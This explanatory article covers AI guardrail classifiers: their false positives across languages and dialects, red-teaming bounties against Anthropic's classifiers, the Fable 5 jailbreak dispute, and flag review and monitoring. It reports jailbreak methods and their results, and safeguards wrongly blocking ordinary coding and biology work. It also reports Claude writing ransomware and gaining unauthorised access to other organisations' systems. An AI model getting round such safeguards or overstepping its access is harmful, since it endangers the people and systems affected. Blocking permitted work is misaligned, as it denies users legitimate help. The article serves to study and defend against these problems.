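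A guardrail can judge the same action differently depending on the language of the user's request. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 guardrails that check an agent's actions before it carries them out. They translated only the user's request, into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, and left the 1,220 recorded actions and their labels unchanged. Some mid-sized open models blocked up to 5 percentage points more harmless actions. Detection of harmful actions fell significantly, by up to 7.4 points, only in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, while the leading commercial models barely changed.

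Some cases were much worse than these averages. With one Turkish request, a guardrail went from blocking 12% of the agent's actions to 92%. The test had only 58 different requests, and a few long ones caused most of the changes, so another set of requests could give quite different averages.

Dialect also affects whose posts are wrongly flagged. In *How AI Fails* (2025), a toxicity classifier wrongly flagged posts in African American English more often than posts in standard American English at every threshold, so adjusting the threshold could not have removed the gap. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) found that 18 of 19 general-purpose models rated texts in African American English as more toxic. The gap in toxicity ratings was much smaller than the gap in professionalism ratings. But developers use such models to label training data,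 so even a small bias could spread to many classifiers.

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) examined errors about particular groups by sending five million queries to five commercial moderation services, using four collections of hateful and harmless text. The services tended to over-block arguments against hate speech, slurs that a group has reclaimed for itself, and harmless text about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. On one partly machine-written collection, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. The services also missed much of the hate speech that avoided slurs. The tests ran between March and August 2024, before OpenAI replaced the model behind its service, so current versions may do better.

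Some of these gaps between groups come from the tests themselves. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group, but the test did not use the same statements for every group. In matched sentences that differed only in the group they named, the false-alarm rate was 3.6 percentage points higher for Black people, with an uncertainty range of 0.2 to 7.8. Eight of GLM's 13 false alarms about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the test included only for some groups. People who use these words are still wrongly flagged, but the remedy is probably better training data on reclaimed slurs. Gaps between groups in missed hate speech remained even after matching.

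### What a blocked user meets

The simplest outcome of a mistaken block is an error message. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, about new options for git hooks, scripts that run automatically when programmers save or share code. Helton received an error stating that the request appeared to violate the usage policy.

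According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, when Anthropic reroutes a flagged request from a Fable model to a weaker one, it notifies the user, and the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back. The classifiers also read files, search results and stored memories, so text the user didn't write can trigger a block. Anthropic tries to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards by charging for some requests that it blocks before any reply, including those in biology. It says these categories have its lowest false positive rates, but a biologist whose legitimate request is blocked by mistake still pays for it.

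When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, users could not see the safeguards on requests about developing advanced language models. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic said that people can probe visible safeguards, while invisible ones can be narrower and cause very few false positives. It soon apologised and made the safeguards visible, and told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The change was probably right even if it caused more false positives, because users can't contest one they don't know about.

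### Identity checks for security work

Security professionals can apply for looser safeguards through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which has three tiers.

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to incidents, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
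| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems, building attack tools | Organisations | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | None |

Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Members normally have to let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse. Anthropic may turn down applicants it can't verify, and it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Every tier forbids some activities, such as extortion. Approved members may still find permitted work blocked. They can contest false positives through a form, according to an Anthropic email published by Fintable (2026).

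These requirements are hardest on small applicants. A large company applying for Red Team Access can submit its annual report and security certificates. A small testing firm without an established accreditation needs at least two certified testers, a year-old business registration and evidence of recent work.

./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a blog post by a product engineer, describes how a safeguard burdened someone trying to secure their own product. Claude Code found a flaw in the product that took one line to fix, and then a safeguard stopped the work. The engineer objected to providing ID, waiting for approval and accepting data retention to secure a product they already controlled. They used GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, to confirm the flaw and help fix it.

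Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* that Anthropic's usage policy permits security research on one's own systems, and that the account it reports comes from one person and doesn't name the Claude model. The objection about data retention is only partly right, because organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos models can keep it. Other defenders have had similar trouble. Сизов (2026) reports in *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic* that the security expert Matt Suiche told TechCrunch that merely asking Fable for secure code triggered a switch to a weaker model.

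Helton was approved within a few days but found the vetting weak. Claude then wrote ransomware, malicious software that locks files until the victim pays, even though the programme forbids it. The safeguards, which had earlier blocked a harmless question, failed to prevent this. This happened in April 2026, and Anthropic has since reorganised the programme, so members may have a different experience now.

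Anthropic openly accepts that its caution burdens honest users. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked because refining the classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. A later security classifier also flagged ordinary coding more often. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote its biology policy, retrained the classifier and reduced biology-related switches by about 85%. It checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but it didn't publish a detection rate, so outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction came from letting more harmful requests through.

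### Is there no free lunch?

Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, argue that any attempt to make a guardrail miss less harm necessarily makes it less useful, because it blocks more harmless content, makes answers worse or adds delay. They tested commercial services, open models and general-purpose language models on ten collections of prompts, five of attacks and five of ordinary requests or harmless ones that look suspicious. All of the researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the guardrails they rank among the most balanced.

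When Kumar and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to reason step by step, its F1 score on one collection of attacks rose from 0.925 to 0.983, but its score on harmless prompts that look harmful fell from 0.963 to 0.821.

Other results contradict it. Enkrypt's service beat one from Guardrails AI on all ten collections and was about seven times faster. In a comparison that didn't include Enkrypt's products, Gemini with detailed instructions matched or beat OpenAI's moderation service on every collection but took roughly twice as long. A deployer can therefore reduce both kinds of error by changing products, though the new product is sometimes slower.

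Deployers have to trade false alarms against misses only when they adjust the threshold of a single classifier, which Kumar and colleagues didn't test. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but generally increases misses. A better classifier separates the scores of harmful and harmless prompts more clearly, which can reduce both kinds of error. On XSTest, LR-Guard flagged fewer harmless prompts than Llama Guard 4 and missed only a fifth as many harmful ones.

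Classifiers can improve only so far. If 1,000 people send exactly the same question and one of them intends harm, the application has to block everyone or no one unless it has other information, such as who is asking. The need for that information is the best argument for verification programmes, despite their burdens.

### When is a wrongful block worth accepting?

An engineer writing on ./techtipsy argues that Anthropic's safeguards make the world less safe, because criminals use models without safeguards while defenders wait for approval. The engineer had the skill to switch to another model, but someone less persistent might have left the flaw in place. A patient who can't get an answer about a drug interaction might guess.

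Anthropic's reply is that for a few very severe harms, many wrongful blocks are worth accepting. The earlier rule for setting a threshold compared the cost of a miss, *M*, with the cost of a false alarm, *A*, given the share *p* of requests that are harmful. That rule assumed that a block prevents the harm. If it prevents only a share *q*, because some attackers will get the same help elsewhere, blocking makes sense when

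*p* × *q* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *A*

Suppose one in a billion flagged biology requests would otherwise lead to a disaster costing $1 trillion, and blocking would prevent half of such disasters. Each block then prevents an expected loss of $500, which is more than an hour of most biologists' time is worth. Suppose also that one in a thousand flagged security requests would lead to $100,000 of damage, and blocking would prevent only 1% of it because attackers can use other models. Each block then prevents an expected loss of $1, which is less than the cost of even a short delay for an honest engineer.

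These figures are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. If the true rate in biology were one in a trillion, each block would prevent an expected loss of only 50 cents. Nobody can measure rates that low, so the case for broad blocking in biology rests on judgment. It is still stronger than the case for blocking routine security fixes, because Anthropic's assessments found that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor biological capabilities unavailable elsewhere, whereas a downloadable model was enough to find and fix the engineer's flaw. Blocking may be easier to justify for more advanced attacks, because fewer models can help with them.

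A false alarm about self-harm can be as dangerous as a miss, because either can leave someone without help. It is therefore safer to offer a helpline and continue the conversation than to refuse. Most of the retailer's misses would lead to a rude reply or a mistaken refund, so it has little reason to block as broadly as a company trying to prevent biological attacks.

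## How does red-teaming test a guardrail, and what does a passed test show?

Red-teaming measures how a guardrail performs against people who are trying to beat it, which a deployer can't infer from low error rates on ordinary traffic. A pass means only that the testers found no serious weakness with the tools and time they had. The most detailed published results concern Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

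### Ten questions and a bounty

Anthropic tests for universal jailbreaks, which are single prompting methods that work on most harmful questions in a subject. Making a weapon can take many steps, and an untrained person would need reliable help with most of them. Suppose a process has ten steps, and an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each one, independently of the others. The chance of getting all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak makes that chance much higher, because an attack that works for one step will probably work for the rest. Sharma and colleagues used a similar model and took the 60% from their most successful participant, but they stress that it is only an illustration.

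In one red-teaming test, attackers tried to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by an input and an output classifier, answer ten questions about weapons. They were recruited through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. Of 800 applicants, 405 were invited and about 183 took an active part. The reward rose with the number of questions answered, up to $15,000. Participants knew how the system was built, and for most of the programme they could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed.

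A guarded model may give an answer that is too vague to be dangerous, so the test had to define what counted as a success. Sharma's team put the same questions to a model without safeguards and had a language model turn its answers into a rubric of key facts. Another language model then counted how many of those facts appeared in a participant's answer. The answer counted as a success if it scored at least half of the unprotected model's average. For example, if the unprotected model averaged 12 facts, a participant's answer needed at least 6.

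### The results of 2025

Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. The estimate is rough and relies partly on self-reported time. None of the reports answered all ten questions, although nine answered more than six. Under a stricter standard, which required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report answered more than five.

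The choice of questions affected the result. Only four reports contained an answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 contained an answer to the easiest. If all ten questions had been as easy as that one, the same participants might well have produced a universal jailbreak.

These results belong to the prototype that refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, so they don't show how a less strict version would do.

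The next version refused far less, and Sharma and colleagues first tested it with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. Adding classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, and no single technique then got answers to all the target questions.

Human attackers then did better against the classifiers. In February 2025, Anthropic ran a public demonstration with eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. One of the four had a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic judged another's to be borderline universal.

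The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. On a live service, Anthropic could have investigated accounts that kept triggering flags and updated the classifiers once it found a weakness.

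The tests also had faults. One apparent universal jailbreak reported in the original bounty was caused by a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. Many of the highest-scoring answers scored well because of their volume, and Sharma and colleagues think they would have been much less useful to an attacker than their scores suggest. In the demonstration, the grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for one question.

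### The results of January 2026

Cunningham and colleagues used the same method to compare their four designs, from the original pair of classifiers to the final system with a probe. They set eight questions and offered rewards of up to $25,000 or $35,000, depending on the campaign. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the questions that scored at least half as high as the unprotected model's answers.

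Some designs were tested much more than others, so the main measure is vulnerabilities found per query. The intervals in the table are calculated from the published counts, assuming that vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a steady rate.

| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10 to 32 |
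| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 to 32 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 3 to 21 |
| Probe, then probe plus classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28 |

Four of the 13 attacks on the oldest design got answers to all eight questions, and the people who found them reported spending an average of 27 hours. One attack on the exchange classifier also got all eight answers, after 100 hours. No attack from the bounty got the cascade to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. About 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system revealed one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak, even when answers needed only half as much detail as an unprotected model's.

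However, Cunningham and colleagues mention, only in a footnote, that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks in the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. This may be the paper's most informative result for a deployer, because bounty participants had sent more than half a million queries without finding a weakness that other people could find by working in a different way.

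### Is two in 226,000 better than 13 in 695,000?

The exchange classifier's vulnerability rate was less than half that of the older pair, but the 95% intervals overlap almost completely. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two rates are the same, so it is better to compare the counts directly. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries sent to the two systems, or 24.5%. If the systems were equally robust, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have had a 24.5% chance of turning up in the exchange classifier. The chance of its having two or fewer would then be

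Σ C(15, *k*) × 0.245ᵏ × 0.755¹⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.25, summed over *k* = 0, 1, 2

where C(15, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* vulnerabilities out of 15. A gap this large in the exchange classifier's favour would therefore appear about a quarter of the time by luck alone. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size, Anthropic would need more than two million queries against each system.

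Together, the three newer designs had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the old one. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in favour of the newer designs roughly one time in twenty. This is better evidence of progress, but the test changed partway through. For the last two systems, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with rubrics, and raised the reward for universal attacks. These changes probably made serious vulnerabilities easier to find. But the researchers also cut the reward for attacks that answered fewer questions, which may have discouraged people from looking for them.

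The newer designs are probably more robust than the old pair, partly because the exchange classifier closed a gap that attackers had been using. The counts can't show how much more robust they are, or which of the three is best.

Cunningham and colleagues also point out that the fastest discovery of a vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours, longer than in any other system. This is weak evidence, because the fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single discovery, even if the systems are equally hard to break.

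The true uncertainty is larger than the intervals in the table. Participants sent the final system nearly two queries a minute, so many must have been small variations on the same idea. A thousand variations by one person provide much less information than a thousand attempts by different people.

### What zero findings can rule out

If each trial has a probability *p* of success, the chance that *n* independent trials all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with zero successes is the one that makes this chance 5%:

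(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the source of the rule of thumb for a classifier with no errors. Testing of the final system found no universal jailbreak in 198,000 queries, which gives an upper limit on the rate of about 15 per million queries, or one in 66,000. If the true rate were that high, another campaign of the same size would find three on average.

The same calculation works for people. None of the 183 active participants in the first bounty found a universal jailbreak, which is compatible with a success rate of up to 1.6% among similar people. In the public demonstration, one of 339 participants succeeded, or 0.3%. This is well within that range, so the second result is consistent with the first. The comparison is loose, since the two tests used different questions and different subjects.

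Both the vulnerability rates and the 3/*n* limit apply only to comparable trials. For false positives, it is fair to assume that later trials will be comparable, because harmless users don't try to trigger a classifier and next month's customers will probably write much as this month's did. Attackers, by contrast, learn from each refusal and focus on where the system seems weakest. They may also have better tools or stronger motives than people working for a bounty. Sharma and colleagues note that their participants were paid once they got answers with half the detail of the unprotected model's, so they had little reason to look for more powerful attacks.

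Attackers can also share what they find. A universal jailbreak might take 200,000 queries to discover, but the next person who uses it needs only one. Once a jailbreak is shared, the rate at which attackers discover jailbreaks no longer indicates how often attacks will succeed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, although the expert effort required differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart.

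It is therefore more useful for a deployer to know how much work it takes to break the guardrail, and whether anyone would notice the attempt before it succeeded, than to know the vulnerability rate. Vulnerability rates are still useful for comparing versions of a guardrail if the questions, rewards and participants stay the same.

### The tests before Fable 5's launch

Anthropic's June 2026 release of Fable 5 shows what can happen after a guardrail passes its tests. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected partners and with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, so Fable 5's safety for general use depended heavily on its classifiers.

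Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes Fable 5 and its tests, reports a public bounty with about 100,000 attempts and roughly 1,000 hours of effort. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, and only two attacks completed a single task. A private bounty received 2,000 submissions, and none succeeded. Anthropic also built an automated attacker that could restart or rewind a conversation whenever the classifiers blocked it. The attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8, an earlier model with weaker safeguards.

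The bounty was a weaker test than one might assume from its numbers. The public part used Opus 4.8 with a similar set of safeguards, so most of the 100,000 attempts weren't against Fable 5. Participants had no programming access to the model and couldn't build highly automated attacks, although automated tools had helped outside experts break the earlier cascade. Unlike Anthropic's own automated attacker, they also couldn't go back a step after a block.

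Specialists made faster progress. Within a few hours, UK AISI had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but not to complete long tasks reliably. UK AISI warned that its results were interim and that the time taken didn't measure how robust the safeguards were, because it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test. Trajectory Labs used Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards to find a way to exploit a flaw in Firefox. It needed five days to adapt the attack to the launch version.

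Anthropic published these results without claiming that the safeguards were unbreakable. It expected them to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but said at launch that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible. It aimed to make attacks slow and difficult enough that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them on a large scale.

### A finding, a ban and a new classifier

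Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Within days, someone claimed to have broken its safeguards, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. In a separate finding that had much larger consequences, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

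The US government learned of Amazon's report and imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. Tom's Hardware reported that the order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic staff who weren't US citizens. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone.

In effect, Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much the finding mattered. Anthropic's account says that less capable models, including one that anyone can download, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. If so, the technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. However, Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and had a strong interest in the outcome. The comparisons also covered only the vulnerabilities in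 Amazon's report, so they don't show what else the technique might have produced with more effort.

The difficulty arose partly because Anthropic had deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests it considered probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. An attack can get past the classifier and still reach only material inside this margin, such as help with routine defensive work. Anthropic says Amazon's finding was of this kind. A wide margin protects against small errors, but it also lets outsiders find many apparent jailbreaks that do little harm.

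Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier on the behaviour that Amazon had reported, and says that it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. This result covers only an attack that Anthropic already knew about and had designed the classifier to stop, so it provides little evidence about new attacks or even variations on the old one. A 99% block rate may also matter less against a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic responds that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker.

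The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the size of this increase, so outsiders can't weigh it against the 99%. Before the change, an IBM security researcher quoted in SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* said that Fable 5 was already rejecting harmless tasks such as reading a blog post.

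Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong" (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). If CAISI did hold that view of the old safeguards, the government banned and then restored a model whose guardrails its own testers rated highly throughout.

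The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the result a fragile truce. Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for outside researchers to report possible cybersecurity jailbreaks in Fable 5. It also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and set up a team to watch the main reporting channels day and night.

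### How serious is a jailbreak?

The dispute might have been shorter if both sides had agreed beforehand on how to rate a jailbreak. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has since drafted a scale from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). In its proposal, Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for
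- how little effort and skill it takes to use
- how easily an attacker could learn of it

A jailbreak that adds nothing beyond what existing tools can do gets an overall rating of 0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw before any other tool could find it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

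This is a better basis for a decision than knowing only that someone got past a classifier. But the first score, on which all the others depend, requires a judgment about what attackers can already do, and a developer rating jailbreaks of its own product has a reason to judge in its own favor. The draft partly guards against underrating by letting reviewers raise the calculated level but not lower it. Having an outside body such as CAISI or UK AISI check the first score would be a stronger safeguard.

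### What testers and classifiers give each other

Red-teaming helps build a guardrail as well as test it. For Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic started with examples of harmful exchanges, then repeatedly added attacks from its automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because these would allow large-scale abuse. Red-team attacks also helped set thresholds, as with the first stage of the cascade.

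Attacks used to train or tune a classifier are not a fair test of it. When Cunningham and colleagues compared their probe with other classifiers, they used only exchanges from red-teamers who had contributed nothing to the training data. Separating the data by person is stricter than separating it by message, because one person's attacks tend to resemble each other. Even so, a threshold tuned to known attacks may be wrong for kinds of attack nobody has tried yet.

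Adding a new attack to a classifier's training data can make it flag more harmless requests that look similar, as happened with Fable 5 and ordinary coding. After each such update, a developer should measure false positives on ordinary traffic again, along with the block rate for the new attack.

In an account of its work with CAISI and UK AISI, Anthropic says it gave government red-teamers direct access to classifier scores. Testers can use the scores to tell whether a blocked attempt almost worked, which they can't tell from a refusal alone. Real attackers wouldn't normally have this help, so a break found this way may overstate the immediate danger, but the developer can fix the weakness before someone finds it without the scores. Anthropic adds that repeated testing by the same teams uncovers more complex weaknesses than a single evaluation does.

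### Testing the whole application

Results for a model alone poorly predict how a guarded application will perform. Sharma and colleagues took a sample of prompts from their first bounty and reran them on several versions of the system. The attacks succeeded 16% of the time against a model without refusal training, 14% against the normal model and 0.5% with both classifiers added. Testing only the normal model would have overestimated the success rate by a factor of 28. Even the model without refusal training often didn't give the dangerous answer, because many participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the classifiers.

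Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show the same difference on a larger scale. In a test of exploiting flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Mythos 5 gained full control in more than half of the 41 test environments. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs on the same test. Both results are necessary because the Mythos 5 figure indicates what an attacker could gain if the classifiers failed. The safeguards flagged runs after 27 turns on average, so a tester should also check what an agent did before the system stopped it. None of these runs included an attempt to evade the safeguards, which the bounties were meant to test.

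A guardrail can also fail because of faults in the application around a sound classifier. The error that released 128 extra tokens was not a misclassification, and during their own work Cunningham and colleagues found other software bugs that acted as jailbreaks. They recommend testing the system end to end.

The retailer can therefore learn almost nothing about its own chatbot from its model provider's red-team results on weapons, because the chatbot has different rules, documents and tools. It could list ten outcomes that must never happen, such as revealing another customer's address or refunding the same order twice. Staff and hired testers could then try to cause them through the normal chat window, using a copy of the order database. The retailer should repeat the exercise whenever it changes the model, the policy or a threshold, and keep some of the successful attacks out of any tuning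 for use in later tests.

A red-team test should also judge each attack by its outcome, not by whether the classifier flagged it. An attack that gets past the classifier is a minor finding if a chatbot's refund tool then rejects the payment. If the chatbot reveals a customer's address, the finding is serious even if the classifier flags the message a second later.

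## What has to happen after a classifier flags something?

A flag has no effect until a person or a program acts on it. Blocking is the simplest response, because the application can do it automatically within the same second. Any other response takes more work, because someone has to rank the flags, read the most important ones, decide what to do about the account, hear appeals and use the results to improve the classifier. If one of these steps is missing, even a perfect classifier may have no effect.

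### Blocking at once and reviewing later

A classifier that blocks replies has to decide before the user sees them, so it must be fast and can't consider what the user does afterwards. If the classifier instead flags a conversation for later review, the provider may have hours to examine it. It can use a slower, better model, wait until the conversation ends, and compare it with the account's other activity that week. But by then the user already has the reply. If a retailer's chatbot gives a stalker a customer's address, a review the next morning is too late to keep it secret. Blocking is therefore better for replies that are harmful by themselves, and later review is better for harm that takes many requests.

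Serious attacks often take many requests. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords and keys from one session to the next. Many of these tasks could have passed for ordinary system administration. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues) proposes reviewing such activity in bulk by having a model summarise each interaction and then summarise the summaries, so that a reviewer can see what an account is doing overall.

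A monitor's instructions should specify whose behaviour to judge. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) compares monitors that receive one message with monitors that receive the whole conversation so far. Some are instructed to judge the assistant's actions rather than the user's requests. This makes sense for deciding whether a model did harm, but the requests also matter when deciding what to do about an account, because someone who asks for ransomware and is refused may try again elsewhere.

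Counting flags across an account can make a mediocre classifier much more useful. Suppose 50,000 accounts each have 20 conversations a day, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. That gives about 10,000 false flags a day. If they fall at random, a harmless account has about a 0.1% chance of collecting three or more in one day. A rule that sends an account to a reviewer only if it gets at least three flags in a day would therefore send about 50 harmless accounts. The same rule would catch 96% of accounts that spend the whole day on fraud, even if the classifier flagged only 30% of their conversations.

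False flags cluster in certain accounts. A biologist's conversations resemble each other, so a classifier that misjudges one will probably misjudge others. Ranking accounts by their number of flags therefore puts honest people with sensitive jobs near the top of the list, along with persistent abusers.

### Ranking, review, action and appeal

Ranking flags by likelihood multiplied by the severity of the harm is better than ranking them by the classifier's score alone, which puts a message that is 95% likely to be rude ahead of one that is 10% likely to be a death threat. Urgency also matters, because a reviewer can probably leave a suspected refund fraud until tomorrow, but acting on a message from someone in danger may be useless after an hour.

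After a classifier flags something, a human reviewer confirms the misuse or clears the false alarm. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes combining human review with automated detection, in which several classifiers run at once, each for a different kind of harm. The reviewer needs context beyond the flagged sentence. For a suspicious refund request, a retailer's staff would want the full conversation, the order history and any earlier flags on the account.

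The response to a flag can be mild or severe. Anthropic may temporarily apply more sensitive filters to users who repeatedly break its rules, and it removes them after a period with few or no violations. It acknowledges that its detection misses some violations and flags some harmless content. More sensitive filters produce more false alarms, so if unreviewed flags counted as violations, a wrongly flagged user could struggle to get the filters removed. A person should review flags before they count against a user.

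Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the company responded to the most notable operations it found between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic disrupted the activity, used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and shared information with authorities and other companies where appropriate. Because these cases weren't typical, they don't show how Anthropic handles an ordinary flag.

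Users can appeal a decision only if they know about it. When the application blocks a message, the user can complain at once. But flags can also build up on an account without the user's knowledge, and the first sign may be a ban. This is a strong reason for the provider to have someone read the conversations before banning a user, and to tell the user which rule they appear to have broken.

Reviewers' decisions and successful appeals can both become training data for the classifier. However, people appeal against false alarms and almost never against misses, so a classifier retrained mainly on appeals would become steadily more lenient. Reviewers therefore also need to label some conversations that nobody flagged. After a flag reveals a problem, Anthropic may adjust not only the classifier but also the main model's standing instructions or the reward models that score its replies during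 training.

### How many reviewers do 10,000 flags need?

Consider a service with a million conversations a day and a classifier that flags 1% of them. If a reviewer spends two minutes on each flag, the work takes

10,000 × 2 / 60 ≈ 333 hours a day

or 42 eight-hour shifts. Since most people work five days out of seven, the service would need about 58 reviewers, before allowing for holidays and illness. Two minutes is also optimistic for an agent's transcript, which may run to hundreds of steps. At ten minutes per flag, the same queue would need 208 shifts a day. When harm is rare, nearly all of that time goes on false alarms.

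Suppose the service has only ten reviewers. They can read 2,400 flags a day, and the other 7,600 join a backlog that reaches 53,200 within a week. The ranking then acts as a second threshold, because nobody reads flags ranked below 2,400th. Lowering the classifier's threshold to catch more harm would mostly lengthen the backlog. The service would do better to improve the ranking, group flags by account or add a model as a second reader.

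Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a two-stage search of the company's internal records for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The first stage scanned about 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training, for signs of internet access such as public web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The review found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. At two minutes per transcript, people would have needed more than 300,000 hours to read the 9.2 million.

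An earlier, narrower search had covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It missed the fourth, from January 2026, because it did not cover a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic found the overlooked set in August while gathering material for an outside evaluator. Later searches can correct such omissions only if the records still exist.

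The retailer has an easier problem. Its classifier flagged 67 of 1,000 messages. At 1,000 messages a day, one employee could read all the flagged ones in a little over two hours.

### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

Reading every conversation again with a separate model is expensive. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction for Claude to assess the conversation's safety. Claude states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. It also gives a one-sentence explanation.

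The method takes little extra computation because the model has just processed the conversation, and the server still holds the results in a store called the KV cache. The model has to process only the new instruction and generate a short answer. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news account of the method, puts the extra computation at under 2%. Users don't see the assessment, and it isn't added to the conversation that Claude reads on the next turn.

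On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of those the classifier had rated high priority, with a false positive rate of 1%. The stronger classifier was a language model with written instructions, so these figures measure agreement between two models. If the stronger classifier caught 90% of all harmful conversations and self-assessment caught none of the rest, self-assessment's true detection rate would be about 70%. The figures could also understate self-assessment's accuracy, because some of the apparent false positives may be misuse that the stronger classifier missed.

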